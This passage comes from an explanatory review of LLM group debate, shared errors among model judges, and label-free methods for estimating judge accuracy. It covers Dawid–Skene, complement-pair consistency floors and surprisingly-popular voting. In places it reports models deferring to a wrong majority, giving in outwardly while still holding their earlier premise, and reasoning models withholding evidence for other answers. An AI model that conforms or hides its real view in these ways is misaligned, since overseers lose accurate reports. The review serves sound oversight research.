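| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
| The other judges' verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
| The other judges' verdicts and reasons | 94% |

Most of the agreement appeared even when the judges saw nobody else's answer. Shu also found that 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority the judge had seen, but this is harder to attribute to conformity because judges who looked again alone must mostly have moved the same way for their agreement to rise so much. When judges saw random verdicts, 89.5% of changes followed the random majority, which is better evidence of conformity. But 82% of the random verdicts labelled the program "correct", and most of the programs were correct, so some judges may just have been fixing their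 own mistakes.

The 291 programs were also easier than the rest. Of the programs that dropped out in the first round of discussion, 31% had started with a 4–3 vote, compared with 4% of those that remained. One judge caused most of the unreadable verdicts, and the pattern held when that judge was excluded. In a smaller test on maths problems, one round of discussion raised unanimity from 74% to 97% and the number of unanimous errors from one to seven.

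### Right majorities lost and wrong ones repaired

Average accuracy can hide changes in both directions. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted them separately for three copies of one model answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. These are the results for GLM-4.6 on 200 questions:

| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong |
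|---|---|---|
| First majority right | 146 | 6 |
| First majority wrong | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell by only half a point, from 76.0% to 75.5%, but discussion changed the outcome of eleven questions.

Groups lost a correct majority in 253 of 6,925 discussions. In the 6,525 discussions that used locally run models, groups lost 251 correct majorities but corrected 804 errors, which raised accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points. Individual Qwen models varied widely, losing between 5% and 48% of their correct majorities.

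Some of the repairs might have happened without discussion. In a follow-up, Li, Liu and Yuen had copies start from the same first answers but revise them privately. The private groups were 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than the discussing groups when a tied vote counted as wrong. When ties were scored as a random choice between the tied answers, the private groups ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate. Much of the discussing groups' advantage therefore came from breaking ties.

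Gains over a simple vote on the first answers tend to be smaller. Batra and colleagues found improvements of 0.5 to 1.2 points, and the smallest was within the margin of error. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after discussion than after private reconsideration. Over five rounds of discussion in *Debate or Vote* (2025), the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 80% on medical questions but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic.

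Discussion can also make individual models more accurate without making their majority vote more accurate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared five GPT-4o agents that read each other's reasoning with agents that reflected alone. On questions where the agents had disagreed, reading the others' reasoning raised individual accuracy from 42.2% to 45.9%. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether or not the agents read each other's reasoning. This can happen if the agents that switch to the right answer join a majority that would have won without them.

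### Conformity and shared mistakes in small models

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested groups of ten identical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On difficult exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. That figure includes cases where the common answer was right, so a high rate isn't necessarily a fault. But the group's accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 66.7% when the same models revised their answers alone.

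Ministral-3-8B failed differently on hard maths problems. After reading the other answers, its copies abandoned right answers 70% of the time, and the group's accuracy was 20.7%, compared with 48.3% when the copies revised privately. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the failure to the longer prompts, which seem to have disrupted the model's reasoning. Conformity can't explain it, because the copies adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time and agreed with each other less than they did after revising alone. At least one copy had the right answer on 53% of the problems, so the vote often discarded a right answer.

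In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), groups of three small models discussed whether another model's solution was correct until they all agreed or reached five rounds. No group beat its strongest member judging alone, even though the judges could see the reference answer.

Group discussions may fail more often because models reinforce one another's mistakes than because a model gives up a right answer, though the second kind of failure is the most visible. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, examined 100 failed discussions by hand. In 65, the models had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up but wasn't selected as the final answer. That leaves at most 18 in which a model abandoned a right answer to join a wrong majority. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often discussion goes wrong.

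### Conditions that make discussion more useful

Discussion has more to offer when each model knows something the others don't. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the models received different clues, which identified the right answer only in combination. The paper also gives a formula for when a small minority with the right answer can win over the group. It uses three quantities:

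- c is the probability that a model facing a contrary majority states the majority's answer instead of its own.
- a is the probability that a model which does this also adopts the answer privately.
- γ is the rate at which open dissent leads models to the right answer, minus the rate at which it leads them away.

The minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, or equivalently if c is below γ/(γ + a). With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, this limit is about 55%.

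Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by also asking for answers that no other model would see. On their own task and two of three other datasets, discussion helped less the further c rose above the limit. Telling models to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the gain from discussion. Turning off a model's reasoning also increased the gain, because reasoning models more readily adopted the majority's answer in private. Reasoning models also tended to share only the evidence for their own answer. Without labels, a developer could estimate c and a but not γ, because estimating γ requires knowing which changes were corrections.

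Dividing up the reading can help for a similar reason. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal questions, found that a single model often settled on the main clause and missed an exception. When models had different roles, they read different parts of the text, so one could point out the exception to the others. In the company's case, the best outcome is that the model that noticed page 31 persuades the two that didn't.

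Some evidence also supports mixing different models. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that in four domains, combined estimates from small discussion groups were more accurate than the average of many more independent answers. In one comparison by Li, Duan and colleagues, a mixed group scored 72.9% on text tasks, matching the best group of identical models and easily beating the worst, which scored 63.6%. They describe this as no real improvement, but it is valuable to a user without labels, who can't tell which model is best. Other mixed groups mostly scored between the best and the worst.

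Requiring models to give their reasons makes their agreement easier to inspect. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, describe three models that agree on atropine for a slow heartbeat but explain its effect in three incompatible ways. They had models attach a named medical fact to each claim and say whether they agreed with specific claims by other models. The models' reasons became more similar, and the method exposed some contradictions that vague wording would have hidden. Accuracy did not improve, and models can share a false reason as easily as a false answer.

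### Reading the first answers

Users should save each model's first answer and reasoning, and run outside checks, before the models exchange anything. In Shu's full set of 600 programs, the first majority was right 65.3% of the time when the vote was 4–3 and 85.5% otherwise, so close votes are a sensible place to start checking. If the checks come later, the models may also be less likely to act on the results. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that groups that agreed early were more likely to ignore tool results and later corrections, though it doesn't establish that early agreement was the cause.

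First-round disagreement is less useful for deciding whether to hold a discussion. In nine runs by Li, Liu and Yuen, it predicted which correct majorities a group would lose, with an AUROC of 0.88. But disagreement also precedes repairs, and a user can't tell which majorities are correct. Keeping the first majority every time would have saved the 251 correct majorities that were lost, but it would also have prevented the 804 repairs.

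Without labels, a user can still see how many models changed their answers, whether they joined the majority, and whether they cited anything new. In one of Shu's examples, a judge correctly found a bug but then approved the program on the grounds that most of the other judges had. When a model defers to the majority like this, the user has good reason to check the answer again. A better-sounding explanation is less informative, because the model may have written it after deciding. When Batra and colleagues interrupted models that had just read the other answers, 49% to 65% of the eventual changes had already happened before the models wrote any reasoning.

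Stated agreement can also hide what a model still represents internally. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), models that gave in to a unanimous wrong majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in 89% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden from it, and 8% when it was not. The software should therefore keep each model's earlier answer in the prompt as well as in the records.

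None of this shows whether a change from 2–1 to 3–0 corrected a wrong answer or removed a right one. If one of the first answers mentions page 31, the company's lawyer at least knows where to look. But if all three models missed the exception from the start, the first round would be unanimous too.

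## Errors that different models share

Models can agree on a wrong answer without access to each other's work. If two models from different companies both learned that confidentiality agreements usually allow copying, both may overlook a clause that forbids it. A user who asks the second model to check the first will see two matching answers and have no reason to doubt them.

### How two error rates combine

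*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the term "false agreement" for two judges accepting the same false claim. The rate of false agreement depends on how often each judge is wrong and how much their errors overlap.

Take a collection of false claims, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that the two judges wrongly accept. Let E₁ be 1 when the first judge accepts a claim and 0 when it doesn't, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

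Cov(E₁, E₂) = FA − p₁p₂.

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that would arise by chance, and the second is what correlation adds. Suppose that one judge accepts 10% of the false claims and the other accepts 5%:

| Correlation ρ | False agreement | Share of the better judge's errors that the other exposes |
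|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

The last row is the worst case, because two judges can't share more errors than the better one makes. The correlation reaches only 0.69, not 1, because the worse judge also makes errors that the better one doesn't. False agreement can vary tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, without any change in either judge's accuracy.

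### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But when most models choose the same wrong option, checking one against another won't expose the error.

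Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These shared errors distort evaluations that use one model's answers as the answer key. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge in this way overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks their errors as correct when it makes the same ones. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers as wrong when its own answers are wrong.

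Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because both models are accurate. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

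where the expected agreement is what independent models with the same accuracy would show. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, including unrelated models, and accuracy didn't fully explain the pattern.

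#### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine leading models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority served as the answer key. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. The formula for three copies in a group discussion extends to k judges:

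effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

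Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation. When all nine models disagreed with the key, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the items had that label. The models may apply the word more broadly than most people do. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 1.99, when the nine judges chose the better of two chatbot replies, a task with a more definite answer key.

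Newer models are more accurate but share more errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average error correlation was 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. If errors were independent, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 0.6% of the pairs. These judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be by chance.

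Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that corrupting up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but such mistakes could matter more for judges that make so few errors.

The number of effective votes is also a poor guide to accuracy. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the number from 1.88 to 3.83, because small and large models shared few errors. But the enlarged panel was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone were right on 93.3%.

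Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. If all of them are wrong on the same 5% of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that estimates based on pairwise correlation understated this joint failure rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on mathematics, code and science questions with open-ended answers. On multiple-choice questions the rate was close to zero, perhaps because with many models and few options, at least one model will usually pick the right answer.

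### Estimating accuracy from agreement

All of these correlations came from comparing answers with labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposed a way to estimate error rates without labels. Dawid and Skene had patient records in mind, where several observers may record different things and nobody knows the patient's true condition.

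A simplified version shows why this can work. Suppose that yes and no are correct equally often, that each judge is equally accurate on both, and that the judges' errors are independent. Let a = 2 × accuracy − 1 for each judge, so that a is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 + a₁a₂)/2. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives c₁₂ = a₁a₂. With three judges there are three such products, and

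a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would agree with one another on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions. This makes c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24, so a₁² is 0.64 and a₁ is 0.8, which correctly gives the first judge an accuracy of 90%. The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean an accuracy of 10%, so the method has to assume that the judges are right more often than not.

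The full Dawid–Skene method lets judges make different kinds of error at different rates. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) sets out the calculation, which alternates between guessing the answers and guessing the error rates:

1. Start with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat these answers as correct, and work out how often each judge gives each label when each answer is true.
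3. Use these rates to calculate a new probability for every possible answer to each question, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 multiplies the judges' probabilities together:

P(all votes given the truth) = P(vote 1 given the truth) × P(vote 2 given the truth) × …

This is valid only if, once the true answer is fixed, one judge's error says nothing about another's. Suppose instead that judges 1 and 2 are each right 70% of the time and make exactly the same errors, while judge 3 is right 90% of the time and errs independently. The first two always agree, and each agrees with the third on 66% of questions. The formula then gives these results:

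| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Estimated accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% |

The method treats the shared errors as correct answers and ranks the best judge last. The estimates also fit the observed votes perfectly, so a user without labels would see no sign that the results are wrong.

#### More judges don't fix the problem

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that such errors can persist however many judges there are. In one of their models, every judge is better than chance, but on some questions most of the judges give the same wrong answer. Methods that assume the judges are independent treat this agreement as overwhelming evidence, so they still get a fixed share of questions wrong as more judges are added.

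An ideal method that is given the way judges influence one another's votes makes almost no errors when there are enough judges. In the simplest example, judges tend to vote the same way when the correct answer is yes, whether they all vote yes or all vote no, and to split when it is no. The level of agreement therefore reveals the answer, even though no single vote does. A user without labels would have to assume the right pattern of influence or infer it from the votes.

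The Dawid–Skene method has had mixed results. Kohli found that it lowered the nine-judge panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on one dataset and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate a ceiling on false agreement between pairs of models. On film reviews, the measured rate of false agreement exceeded the estimated ceiling for about two thirds of the pairs.

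Newer methods make better use of judges that differ in reliability. *AGORA* (2026) gives more weight to the reliable ones and combines evidence across several aspects of quality. In tests on 100 random panels, its scores matched human ratings more closely than the standard methods' scores did. The paper acknowledges that the method inherits any bias all the judges share, because it learns only from them.

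### Alarms that use only counts

If two judges give different answers to a question, they can't both be perfect, whether or not their errors are independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to lower standards. A user chooses a minimum accuracy, and an alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let every judge meet it.

His example has 25 comparisons between two chatbot answers. GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each marked the first answer as better, the second as better, or the two as tied. The alarm needs only their totals:

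| Verdict | Panel | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | 5 | 4 |
| Second is better | 10 | 18 |
| Tie | 10 | 3 |

Suppose the user wants both graders to recognise at least 80% of each kind of case. GPT-4 called only three ties, so the answer key can contain at most three, because three out of four would be only 75%. By the same reasoning, the key can contain at most five "first" cases, since GPT-4 gave four "first" verdicts, and at most twelve "second" cases, since the panel gave ten "second" verdicts. Those limits add up to only 20 of the 25 comparisons, so at least one grader must recognise less than 80% of some kind of case.

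*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* reports that these totals would trigger the alarm for any requirement above 46%. That threshold seems too low. If the answer key contained 6 "first", 15 "second" and 4 tied cases, both graders could have graded at least two thirds of each kind correctly. The totals therefore rule out only requirements stricter than two thirds.

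A correctly calculated alarm never goes off by mistake as long as the questions have right answers. It doesn't show which grader is at fault or whether the test has a valid answer key. It also misses a lot, because it goes off only when every possible key fails. One grader in the example recognised only 14% of the ties, as judged by human experts. If both graders had given the same 25 verdicts, the alarm would not have gone off, whether they were right or wrong.

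### Proving that two judges share an error

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some agreements between judges are wrong. They put claims into complement pairs, in which exactly one claim is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Each judge considers the two claims separately. A judge that accepts both has contradicted itself, as in the single-model consistency checks. If two judges each accept both claims, they have agreed on a false claim, even if we don't know which of the two is false.

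False agreement can arise in four ways:

| Judge 1 accepts | Judge 2 accepts | Do the verdicts prove a shared error? |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | Yes |
| Both claims | Only the false one | No |
| Only the false one | Both claims | No |
| Only the false one | Only the false one | No |

In the middle rows, a user can see that one judge has contradicted itself but cannot see that the other is wrong. In the last row, which is a shared flip, neither judge contradicts itself, so the error looks just like agreement on the truth.

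The consistency floor is the share of pairs on which both judges accept both the true claim and the false one. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two judges consider 100 pairs and both accept the false claim on 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. On six of those 10 pairs, both judges also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. A user without labels can prove that the judges share at least six errors, but can't find the other four.

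#### Why no calculation can find the rest

To see how much the verdicts leave open, suppose that on another 80 of the 100 pairs, the only claim both judges accept is the true one, and that on the last 10 they accept no claim in common. A user without labels sees only the first two columns of this table:

| Claims that both judges accept | Pairs | Fewest possible false agreements | Most possible |
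|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exactly one | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 6 | 90 |

The middle row combines the four hidden errors with the 80 correct agreements. False agreement is 6% if the claim that both judges accept is true in all 84 pairs, and 90% if it is false in all of them. Both extremes fit the verdicts, so the verdicts alone can't provide tighter bounds. Gorbett and colleagues call such bounds sharp.

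A relabelling argument proves that shared flips are undetectable. When both judges accept claim A and reject claim B, they agree on the truth if A is true and make a shared flip if B is true. The user sees the same verdicts either way, so any calculation that uses only the verdicts must give the same result in both cases. Because the answer key can be changed separately for each pair of claims, the user cannot work out even the total number of shared flips.

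The proof that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the CCS loss relies on a similar freedom to choose which answers count as true. More unlabelled verdicts wouldn't remove that freedom, but an assumption about how the judges err could. The Dawid–Skene method gets its estimates by assuming that judges err independently, and shared errors violate that assumption.

#### How much the floor catches

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on up to five datasets. They compared each model's own answers with those of probes that read its activations. To get a model's answer, they asked it whether a claim was true, without letting it reason first, and counted the answer as Yes if the model gave that word a probability above 50%.

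Two kinds of probe were trained with labels. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits a weight to each activation. The table gives the share of false agreement proved by the floor, then the share made up of shared flips. The rest falls into the middle two rows of the four-way table.

| Source of the verdicts | Simple facts | Questions about a passage | Does one text imply another? | Film reviews |
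|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 98%, 0% | 74%, 5% | 71%, 4% | 85%, 1% |
| Models' answers, adjusted | 78%, 1% | 33%, 29% | 30%, 27% | 45%, 17% |
| Mass-mean probes | 77%, 1% | 5%, 73% | 21%, 47% | 34%, 26% |
| Logistic probes | 48%, 18% | 37%, 25% | 39%, 23% | 37%, 30% |

The first row looks impressive mainly because the models answered Yes too readily, so they often accepted both claims. For the second row, Gorbett and colleagues raised the threshold until each model answered Yes as often as its mass-mean probe did, and the floor then caught much less.

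The probes had learned from both claims in each training pair, which encouraged them to give the two claims opposite verdicts. Training mass-mean probes on only one claim from each pair raised the floor's share on questions about a passage from 5% to 20%. Training judges to be consistent will therefore lower the floor, even if the judges share as many errors as before.

A user mainly needs to know what share of the claims that two judges both accept are false. With the adjusted answers, this share was between 8% and 37% for a typical pair of models on the three harder datasets, and the provable floor was between 2% and 11%. For the probes, the share was 5% to 22%, and the provable floor was 0.5% to 5%.

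### Why probes shared fewer errors

One might expect probes to share fewer errors than written answers, because models could reach the same answer through different internal representations. The probes did have less false agreement, but the decomposition shows that this was almost entirely because they were more accurate. The table gives percentages of all false claims:

| | Expected by chance, p₁p₂ | Added by correlation | False agreement |
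|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, adjusted to mass-mean probes | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Answers, adjusted to logistic probes | 10.5% | 4.0% | 14.5% |
| Logistic probes | 4.6% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

The chance term fell by four to six points, while the correlation term hardly changed. The correlation itself was no lower for the probes, at 0.28 for the mass-mean probes compared with 0.25 for the models' answers.

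The comparison with the models' answers favours the probes, because only the probes learned from labels. Training both probes in a pair on the same examples might also have led them to share some errors. When the researchers trained the two probes on separate examples, the correlation between logistic probes fell by 0.043, but false agreement stayed the same.

#### Mixing model families

Choosing models from different families is a common way to seek independent opinions. It lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for mass-mean probes and from 0.42 to 0.35 for logistic probes. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% for mass-mean probes, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% for logistic probes.

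Two of the five families contained only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. Excluding them made the logistic figures equal, at 8.4%, and left the mass-mean figures unchanged. The benefit of mixing families was therefore at most one percentage point, while false agreement between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

Picking the two models with the least correlated errors can lead to more false agreement than picking another pair. On simple facts, that pair had 4.9% false agreement, while the best pair had 0.6%. Weak models tend to make more varied errors, but they make so many that chance agreement outweighs the benefit of lower correlation.

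Other panels also show correlations between judges from different companies. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined judges from two companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

### Ranking the suspicious agreements

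The floor proves that shared errors exist, but it doesn't show where they are outside the contradictory pairs. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained detectors to rank the claims that two probes accept, so that people could check the most suspicious ones first. Each detector takes both models' activations as input and learns from labelled examples of true and false agreement.

They compared the detectors with a simpler ranking that needs no further training. It takes whichever probe is less certain and measures how far its score is from 0.5. If two probes give a claim 0.97 and 0.58, the distance is 0.08, so the claim goes near the top of the list. The table gives the average AUROC, here the chance that a shared error ranks above a correct agreement:

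| Ranking | Labels needed after training the probes | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same dataset | From that dataset | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Detector trained on other datasets | From other datasets | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Less certain probe | None | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The detectors could save reviewers a lot of work when trained on the same dataset they are used to check. On simple facts, reviewers who checked the top tenth of the mass-mean detector's list would find 78% of the shared errors, but only 38% if the detector had been trained on other datasets.

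Performance on unseen data also varied widely. The mass-mean detectors averaged 0.82 on film reviews but 0.54 on common misconceptions, which is barely better than guessing. For some pairs of models the ranking was almost reversed, with an AUROC as low as 0.11, and a user without labels couldn't tell a reversed ranking from a good one.

A detector that used only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that used both models' activations. Ordinary logistic probes, trained to recognise truth instead of false agreement, ranked the same claims better still, with an AUROC of 0.90 within a dataset. The detectors seem to work by detecting signs that one model is wrong. A developer who has labels from the right kind of data would do better to train a stronger truth probe.

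#### Where the labels came in

Gorbett and colleagues computed the floor from the models' own answers, without labels. Every result with a probe depended on labels, even the supposedly label-free ranking, because the probes had been trained on them. The adjusted answers depended on labels indirectly, since the researchers matched them to those probes. The researchers also needed labels to measure false agreement and correlation, which is how they showed that mixing model families barely helped. A company choosing between two pairs of models would have to check some of the answers to repeat that comparison on its own contracts. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to estimate such correlations.

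The company could compute the floor for its contracts, but it would have to write the complement pairs itself. "The agreement permits copying" and "The agreement prohibits copying" would not work, because both might be false if the agreement never mentions copying. "The agreement permits copying" and "The agreement does not permit copying" are a safer pair, as long as the wording has a settled meaning. If two models each accept both claims in the safer pair, they share an error. If both models accept the first claim and reject the second, they may have read page 31 correctly or both missed it.

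## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

If two of three models miss the exception on page 31, a majority vote rejects the only correct answer. Peer prediction methods try to get honest or correct answers from a group without an answer key, even when most of the group is wrong. Some compare the votes with how people expected the group to vote. Others measure how much one respondent's answer helps to predict another's. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but it compares labels for different questions instead of different respondents' answers to the same question.

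### Answers that are more popular than expected

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they thought others would answer. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered.

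Suppose 65% answer "yes" and the average prediction was 75%. "No" has 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted, so "no" wins.

To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes. In the actual world, where it isn't, 60% do. People know both rates but aren't sure which world they live in, so they predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is lower than they predict, which reveals that the answer is no.

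Votes and confidence alone can't reveal this. In the table, calculated from another version of their model, two questions have the same votes and the same confidence but opposite answers:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
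| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Across 490 questions put to groups of people, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on questions about state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may still be wrong.

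### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec had already used the same idea in 2004 to score individual respondents. In the Bayesian truth serum, everyone gives an answer and predicts the share of the group that will give each answer. Their score has two parts:

- **Information score:** log(actual share of their answer / predicted share of their answer), where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions.
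- **Prediction score:** a penalty that grows as their own predictions get further from the actual shares.

If everyone predicts a 75% yes vote in the Philadelphia example, answering "no" earns an information score of ln(0.35/0.25) = 0.34, and answering "yes" earns ln(0.65/0.75) = −0.14.

People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. In a large group whose members reason this way from the same starting beliefs, each person does best by answering honestly if everyone else does. But Prelec designed the method for subjective questions, and it gives people a reason to state their real opinion whether or not it is correct.

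### Do models meet the assumptions?

These methods assume a common prior, meaning that respondents start with the same beliefs about how people would answer in each possible world. Repeated samples from one model with the same prompt should nearly satisfy this assumption. Different models trained on similar text probably have similar starting beliefs too.

The surprisingly popular rule also needs some respondents who know the right answer and realise that others don't. Samples from one model all draw on the same knowledge, although one might recall Harrisburg when another doesn't. The sample that recalls it would also have to predict that most of the others will say yes. Different models can learn different facts, but a model that has learned a fact may not be able to predict which other models lack it.

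Respondents also need separate information. In the story of the two worlds, each person's answer is a new clue about which world is real. Twenty-five samples from one model are more like twenty-five readings of the same clue. They give a precise estimate of how often the model says yes, but that helps only if the model would answer differently if the truth were different. Suppose a model says that agreements permit copying 90% of the time, whether or not page 31 contains an exception, and predicts a 90% yes vote. The vote matches the prediction in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the exception exists. Models from different companies can have the same problem because they share many errors.

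Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the surprisingly popular rule has no advantage over majority voting in their model of a panel of language models. They calculate the expected votes from how often the models agree across many questions, rather than asking for predictions. Suppose that any two of seven equally accurate models agree 68% of the time, and five say yes. The expected number of yes votes is 5 × 0.68 + 2 × 0.32 = 4.04. The actual number is higher, so yes is surprisingly popular as well as the majority answer. With two options and equally accurate models, this version always picks the majority's answer. It can't represent the knowledge that a particular question is misleading, which was the reason for asking people to predict others' answers about Philadelphia.

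Ai and colleagues also prove that majority voting is the best rule for equally accurate models, and apply the result to repeated samples from one model. But their proof assumes that errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed, which isn't true of a model that keeps making the same mistake.

### Testing the rule on language models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tried the surprisingly popular rule on five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They sampled 25 answers per question from each model and asked separately what percentage of language models would say yes. The table gives the range across models, scored with an answer key:

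| Questions | Number | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 35 | 9–29% | 8–29% | −2.3 to +5.2 |
| Factual questions (BoolQ) | 100 | 61–80% | 60–82% | −1.1 to +2.2 |
| Common sense (Com2Sense, four models) | 100 | 28–77% | 33–75% | −1.8 to +6.1 |
| Forecasts of events after the models' training | 100 | 45–54% | 48–52% | −1.7 to +5.0 |

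The expert questions are the most informative, despite the small sample. The majority was usually wrong on them, which is the situation the rule was meant for, but the rule still rarely picked the right answer. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reversed the rule by picking the answer it rejected, they were right 80% of the time. They conclude that the signal can point away from the truth. But reversing an ordinary majority vote would have worked about as well on these questions, so the 80% is little evidence about the predictions themselves. They also write in an appendix that the rule produced large gains on this exam, but the results for individual models don't support that.

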